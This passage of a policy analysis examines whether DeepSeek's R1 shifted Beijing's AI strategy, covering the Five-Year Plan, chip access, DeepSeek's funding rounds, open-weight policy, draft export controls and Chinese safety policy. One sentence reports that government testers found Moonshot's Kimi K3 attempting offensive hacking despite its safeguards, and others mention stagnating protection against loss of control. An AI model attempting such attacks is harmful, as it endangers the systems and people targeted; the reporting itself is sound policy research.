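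Kyle Chan described Beijing's overall preference similarly in written testimony to the House select committee on China. He wrote that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI, but policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. He thinks limited computing power and capital, as well as official policy, pushed the industry in this direction.

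### General AI enters the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan is the best place to look for a change in what Beijing wants from frontier models, because the Party drafted it after R1 and officials will work from it until 2030. It appeared in two stages. In October 2025, nine months after R1, the Party published its recommendations, a short statement of its priorities that the Fujian provincial government (2025) posted in English. In them the Party called for breakthroughs in AI theory and core technologies, a better supply of computing power and "the edge in AI industrial application", but did not mention large models or general AI. For chips and basic software, by contrast, it was already demanding "unconventional measures".

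They did make it into the final plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation by a project on Chinese legal reform, includes these commitments:

- "actively exploring pathways towards general AI"
- developing general-purpose large language models alongside models for particular industries
- coordinating work on models, chips, cloud services and applications
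- studying whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters
- encouraging work on AI agents, robots and models that handle several kinds of data

The October text most obviously lacked the first two. The difference does not prove that leaders changed their minds over the winter, since the final outline is always far more detailed than the recommendations. Johnson's examples from 2017 and 2023 also show that the idea was not new.

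It is also uncertain how firmly the plan's wording commits Beijing to general AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, Costigan noted that the Chinese term for it can mean AI with many purposes rather than AI as capable as a person, and that the government's 2026 work report left general AI out. In her reading, Beijing considers it worth exploring over several years but does not want the whole industry to chase it. That seems right, since the plan has a whole chapter on spreading AI through the economy but only a clause on general AI.

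Other contributors connected the plan with pressures that predate R1. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China attributed its attention to computing power to export controls. A state think tank puts China's rate of cloud use at about 28%, compared with about 60% in the United States. The rate is low because state companies and government agencies have mostly run their own data centres, and moving them onto large shared clouds would get more out of scarce chips. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, pointed to the chapter on companies. The previous plan called only once for strengthening their role in innovation, while the new one gives leading companies more say over state-funded research. Murphy attributed this to an old worry that too many Chinese discoveries come from universities and state institutes with no commercial reason to use them, though DeepSeek's success would also support the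 approach. He also found the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

### Nvidia, Huawei and DeepSeek's own chips

If DeepSeek changed Beijing's course on self-reliance, the change should show in how Beijing treated Nvidia. By April 2025, the H20 was the most advanced AI chip Nvidia could still sell in China. Nvidia had sold more than a million H20s there in 2024, according to MERICS, while Huawei sold only 200,000 AI chips despite lower prices. In April 2025, the Trump administration required a licence for H20 exports and indicated that it would normally refuse one.

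Washington reversed its position on Nvidia's H20 in July, but Beijing did not rush to accept it. The Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia at the end of that month over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. In December President Trump went further and approved sales of the more powerful H200. Egypt Independent later reported that China had not yet officially cleared H200 imports, but that, according to Reuters, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had received conditional approval to buy some.

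By April 2026, Chinese officials were pressing AI labs to use domestic hardware, according to the USCC (2026), a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Beijing thus appeared to be rationing American chips in 2026 rather than refusing them. Officials let important companies buy some while pushing them towards Chinese ones. Even the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, so American approval did not give Chinese labs the newest hardware.

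DeepSeek's experience with Huawei's chips makes it hard to argue that its success gave Beijing the confidence to turn Nvidia down by showing that Chinese labs could do more with less. MERICS reported in July 2025 that DeepSeek had considered the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's most advanced AI chip, inadequate for training. The 910C combines two of Huawei's earlier 910B chips in one package, a design that reflected the limits of Chinese manufacturing. Its software was a bigger problem. Training a large model requires many chips to work together for a long time, and Huawei's chips still crashed often and could not recover. Developers would also have to rewrite programs made for Nvidia's software.

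Running a finished model is easier than training one, and the full version of DeepSeek's model could run on chips from Huawei and at least three other Chinese designers. R1 may therefore have reassured officials that domestic chips could handle much of the everyday use of AI, which is a weaker form of the argument. But it gave them no reason to think Chinese labs could train the next frontier model without Nvidia, and DeepSeek's place among the companies approved to buy H200s suggests that officials knew this. There were too few domestic chips even for everyday use. Triolo, quoted by Egypt Independent, said that Chinese AI companies "can't get the volume" from domestic suppliers.

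Any new confidence about chips more plausibly came from Huawei. At Xi's symposium in February 2025, where Liang did not speak, Huawei's founder Ren Zhengfei told Xi that his earlier worries about making advanced chips in China had eased. The Cipher Brief, drawing on an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, adds that Ren claimed to lead a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards self-sufficiency of over 70%. Ren had commercial reasons to sound optimistic, but he was also responsible for most of China's AI chips, and what he told Xi bore directly on whether the country could manage without Nvidia.

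Allen, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, made a related argument about US export controls in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which CSIS published on 7 March 2025. He credited DeepSeek with real technical breakthroughs but argued that its success also partly reflected failures in how the United States had applied earlier controls. He thought the controls could still work if Washington stopped large-scale chip smuggling and kept Huawei and SMIC from producing a viable alternative to Nvidia. On this account, the contest depended on chips, and Beijing had good reason to keep investing heavily in them however well DeepSeek did.

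Companies are moving to Chinese hardware in large part because of incentives. Charles Sun of Yale listed several in DigiChina's 2026 forum. The finance ministry had proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies had reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that used Chinese AI chips. The model developer Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the Five-Year Plan was final, because public-sector customers in effect required it.

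### Old slogans and a larger effort

Chinese officials reuse phrases for decades, so a government that says "self-reliance" in both 2018 and 2025 may be spending ten times as much on it the second time. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Triolo judged that AI had gone from one priority among many to the "organizing logic" of China's industrial policy. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), Meicen Sun recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers had still thought of themselves as catching up, whereas many researchers saw confidence in the new plan.

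This is a serious objection to Loke's claim that nothing strategic changed, but it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek was responsible. ChatGPT, the American chip controls and R1 all came between the two plans, and a word count cannot separate their effects. State funding for chips was also growing before January 2025. Each phase of the Big Fund was larger than the one before, and the last was almost as large as the first two combined. More chip funding after R1 would therefore be hard to distinguish from a continuation of the old policy. Substantial state investment in the companies that train frontier models would be better evidence of DeepSeek's influence, because those companies had until then received the least direct support.

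## What Beijing has done since with money, open models and safety rules

That kind of investment came in October 2026, when state-owned companies, state financial firms and the National AI fund put about 28.5 billion yuan into DeepSeek. The state had put in only about 1 billion yuan in June. If R1 changed Beijing's course, state capital should have moved towards frontier labs, the government should have made open release national policy, and safety rules should have taken a new direction after January 2025. Otherwise, labs should still depend mostly on private money, and Beijing's policies on openness and safety should follow from plans made before R1.

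### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek raised no outside money until June 2026, seventeen months after R1. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that the company then raised around 50 billion yuan. Liang led the round himself with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, although earlier speculation was that the Big Fund, the state's chip fund, would lead it. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors in its October round. East Money's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) gives the state's share of each round, as reported in The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

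| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 50 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| State share | 2% | 27% |
| State money | About 1 billion yuan | About 28.5 billion yuan |
| National AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Other state investors | Little or nothing | About 27.5 billion yuan, from China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life, the investment banks CICC and Citic Securities, and others |
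| DeepSeek's value afterwards | About 400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |

State investors supplied about 29.5 billion of the 155.5 billion yuan raised over both rounds, or 19%, but they hold slightly less than 5% of the company. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts DeepSeek's value after the October round at 615.5 billion yuan, so the 28.5 billion they invested in that round bought about 4.6%. The rest of their holding comes from the June round.

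The June terms favoured the National AI fund. Every other investor had to invest through an entity that Liang holds, give up its voting rights and keep its shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The fund got a vote for 1 billion yuan, while the internet company Tencent invested 10 billion and got none. ChinaTalk had warned in January 2025 that officials might demand a golden share. The fund's stake is a little like one, but at about 0.25% it is too small to outvote anybody, and East Money mentions no veto or other special right. The October investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. A partnership's manager normally votes its shares, so the state telecoms companies may have little direct say.

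The jump from 2% to 27% could reflect a decision in Beijing to back DeepSeek. On 8 July Xi urged financial firms to invest for the long term in "hard technology", according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). But he also told them to invest early and in small companies, and DeepSeek was already worth 400 billion yuan. Beijing created the National AI fund for this kind of investment, yet the fund put in the same modest sum both times and has spent only about 3% of its 60 billion yuan on DeepSeek, China's best-known lab.

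All of the increase came from state companies and financial firms. China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the October money, or some 8 billion yuan. The central government controls China Mobile, so officials must at least have approved an investment that large. But the telecoms companies also sell cloud computing, which gave them a business reason to seek ties with DeepSeek.

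DeepSeek's own needs explain the timing better. Partway through the October round, it doubled its target from 50 billion to about 100 billion yuan. The Information's sources attributed this to the rising price of Nvidia's best chips and to fears that an AI bubble would make money harder to raise later. Yicai Global mentions overwhelming demand from investors, which is compatible with both reasons. Private investors supplied about 77 billion yuan, enough to meet the original target without state money. To reach the larger target, DeepSeek needed either state money or much more private money.

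The state's role in Chinese venture funding offers another explanation. Chen cites the data provider Zerone, which found that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. By comparison, 27% is low, and the 2% in June looks like the exception. The comparison is rough, because Zerone measures money promised to investment funds while the DeepSeek figures measure money put into one company. The 27% is also probably an underestimate, because some of DeepSeek's private investors may be managing state money and East Money counts SMIC, the chipmaker that the Big Fund helped build, as an industrial investor rather than a state one.

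These explanations can all be partly right, but the timing is evidence against a sudden change of policy. State investors could not buy into DeepSeek before it sold shares, so their absence in 2025 is not evidence that they lacked interest. Their arrival in late 2026 is also not good evidence that R1 changed their priorities. R1 did make nearly every large Chinese investor, including state investors, want to own part of DeepSeek.

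State funding for the other leading labs follows no common pattern. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University study (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, as a company that grew out of Tsinghua University and took money from both large technology firms and state bodies. It cites a March 2025 Reuters report on $257 million of state-backed funding for Zhipu. The report came two months after R1's release, which may have encouraged the investors, but Zhipu's university origins gave it official connections that DeepSeek lacked. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and these accounts name no state investor in either Moonshot or MiniMax. If Beijing had a policy of backing frontier labs as a group, all of them would probably have received state money.

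The sum is still large compared with July 2025, when MERICS found that models got little direct support. It is about 8% of the third chip fund's 340 billion yuan, and it went to one company. Beijing still prioritizes chips over models, but by a smaller margin than before.

### Who chose open models

Beijing supported open-source software long before R1. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in the Australian policy journal The Strategist, notes that the 14th Five-Year Plan of 2021 prioritised encouraging institutions to share their code. The slogan "open source and openness" goes back to the 2017 AI plan. Neither document was about the weights of large language models, which were not yet an important industry. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the state had mostly created good conditions for developers of open-weight models and seldom subsidised them directly.

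R1 had a clearer effect on companies. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said R1 changed management's mind by showing that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money from related services. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, yet Baidu released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. DeepSeek's own licence for V3 had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, but its licence for R1 allowed almost anything.

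Some Chinese companies have kept models closed, including ByteDance with Doubao. Alibaba withheld the weights of its strongest Qwen models in early 2026, then announced on 19 July that it would release those of Qwen 3.8. Xi had praised openness two days earlier, and The Strategist says he was probably the reason. Alibaba may also have found a way to earn money from open weights, since it now asks outside companies that run its models for a share of their revenue. Technicians at Moonshot told The Strategist that the company's researchers favoured open release, while its marketing team wanted the revenue from closed models. These look like commercial choices, made with some attention to what the leadership seems to like.

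Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, make the case for a deliberate national strategy. They argue that open release suits a country short of computing power because developers elsewhere help improve the models. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to a model whose weights are public. Government offices, banks and the army can run such a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off.

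Cheung and Wang also see a diplomatic advantage. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries became founding members of a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to help developing countries use AI. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, argues that countries which accept Chinese models will also come to accept the technical standards that go with them. On the Sinica Podcast, Trivium China's analysts linked open models to a roughly 15-year-old hope that Chinese technology would win users abroad as an alternative to American technology.

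These advantages explain why Beijing would welcome open models, but they do not show that Beijing chose them. Much of Cheung and Wang's evidence comes from scholars and company staff, and the advantages would be the same if officials had simply noticed that the companies' choices suited them. The dates suggest that this is what happened, because DeepSeek and Alibaba were releasing model weights before R1, and the State Council did not set out detailed support for open-source AI until August 2025, after those models had spread around the world.

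### Xi's speech and Webster's argument

Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026 and spoke there. Li Qiang had opened it the year before, so the leadership's attention to AI had not faded since the meetings of early 2025. Xi called for China to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which many commentators took as an endorsement of open-weight models.

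Webster (2026), who edits DigiChina, disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Xi offered four views on AI in his speech. The first included openness, but in the second he asked for risk awareness, security and controllability, and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. His phrase about openness was also nine years old. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. The Strategist adds that the chair of a governance meeting at the conference issued a statement telling governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property, which leaves room for closed models.

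Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 but did not, so officials must have considered their risks acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to block future releases, because the state already watches the internet closely and the best models need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A cyberattack or a biological threat is more likely to change its policy. American and British government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, though it was much less capable at this than the best American models. Webster also suggests that a country about six months behind America can see what goes wrong there and still have time to block its own next release.

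Webster's argument fits the evidence better than the idea that Beijing had a settled strategy. Still, the fact that officials allowed models to be released is weak evidence of how they weighed the risks. They may have had no procedure for reviewing a model before release, or may have disagreed with one another. Webster is also wary of his own question, which he compares to American scholars' long wait for China to become a democracy. He suggests studying how Chinese politics works instead of why it has not done what outsiders expected.

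### Tiered governance and the Chinese export rules

Chinese lawyers had already proposed a compromise. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose models would only have to file paperwork with a regulator.
- Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls.
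- Models that bear on national security would in principle stay closed.

By late July the state broadcaster's account Yuyuantantian was explaining this "tiered governance" to the public. The commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating the theft or leakage of AI technology as a national security offence.

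On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft export rules. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of the 40 additions are AI technologies. The draft divides the additions into a prohibited and a restricted group. The prohibited group includes tools that write malicious code by themselves, models trained on sensitive national data, and agents built for national defence or core government work. Technology for finding software flaws with AI is in the restricted group, so exporters would need a licence.

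These rules leave most existing trade unaffected. According to the commerce ministry, foreigners could still use even a restricted model through a website, an app or a connection to DeepSeek's servers. Installing such a model on servers abroad would count as an export. The ministry promised reporters automatic licences for open-source releases, issued more or less on application, and technology that is already public would fall outside the rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, while the public consultation ran until 15 November. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites Yuyuantantian as reporting that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

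Concordia AI summed up the controls on 29 October as "not the end of open weight". CNAS saw a potential shift away from open models. Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), takes a position between the two, arguing that Beijing is not stopping the release of open models now but is making clear that it can. The details of the controls support her view. An automatic licence is a small burden, but a company still has to apply for it, so officials learn what the company plans to release and could refuse.

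The ministry gives safety as its main reason, and the rules on malicious code fit that. But the draft also covers the design of stacked AI chips, which has more to do with keeping Chinese technology in the country. One contributor to DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech was earlier unsure whether talk of controls came from worry about AI risks or about leaking know-how, and the draft suggests both.

DeepSeek's success is at most an indirect cause of the draft export rules. Before R1, few foreigners wanted Chinese models, so Beijing had little reason to control their export. The Carnegie Endowment's theory would also predict that a confident government will tighten control. But the ministry has revised this catalogue several times since 2001, and the draft appeared 21 months after R1. It came only months after Mythos, a model from the American lab Anthropic, had found old flaws in widely used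 software and worried Chinese and American officials. Mythos is a better explanation than R1 for the rules on hacking tools.

### Safety policy before and after R1

Concordia AI follows Chinese safety policy more closely than most, and much of the activity it recorded for early 2025 came before R1 or too soon after it to be a response. Its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments on 24 December 2024. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, and allow more outside oversight. Nothing enforces the commitments, but a think tank under the industry ministry asked the signatories to report on their progress by mid-March. Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position Chinese industry had yet taken on safety.

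The China AI Safety and Development Association launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, three weeks after R1's release. Universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks formed it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its founders had probably begun work before R1's release, since three weeks is a short time to assemble such a coalition. The association claimed government support, but officials had not publicly confirmed this. Concordia AI questioned whether the association could test models at all.

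Official planning on AI safety also began before R1. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, called for AI safety oversight and linked it with national security. The standards committee TC260 published the first national AI safety framework that September. Concordia AI sees the measures of February 2025 as steps to carry out the plenum's decision. Those measures included a Politburo session on public security at which Xi put AI risks in the same category as natural disasters and unsafe food. Only a day after R1's release, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that uncontrolled AI competition was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect.

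Concordia AI credits DeepSeek with influence only once, when it calls the sharper focus on AI at the March 2025 meeting of the legislature predictable given the attention DeepSeek had received. That focus was on development, and safety got little space. The planning ministry mentioned safety for the first time in its annual report, but the legislature promised only more research on a general AI law.

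Safety work continued steadily after that. The World AI Conference of July 2025 produced a governance action plan with detailed safety proposals, although Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found it unclear how they would be implemented. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a revision of the Cybersecurity Law that October added AI risk monitoring and safety oversight. For 2026, TC260 made AI agent safety one of its six priorities, and Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* links some of the interest in agents to OpenClaw, a popular agent program. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported on the third version of the national framework, two years after the first.

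Some officials and scholars have become more worried about the most serious AI risks, though at different rates. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a large state-affiliated think tank still ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. By September 2026 China's AI regulator was warning of both loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats. That same month China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. These changes came closer in time to stronger models and diplomacy with Washington than to R1.

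The models themselves have not clearly become safer. Concordia AI, which published its 2026 *State of AI Safety in China* report in July, also tests frontier models. In May it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold.

DeepSeek's most plausible effect on safety policy comes from its decision to release R1's weights openly. A regulator can order a company to change an online chatbot, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. R1 led other Chinese labs to publish their best models, which made the problem much larger for regulators than in 2024. By late September 2026, Concordia AI was asking whether it was safe for China to open-source its best models, and Zhipu had begun releasing GLM-5.3 in stages.
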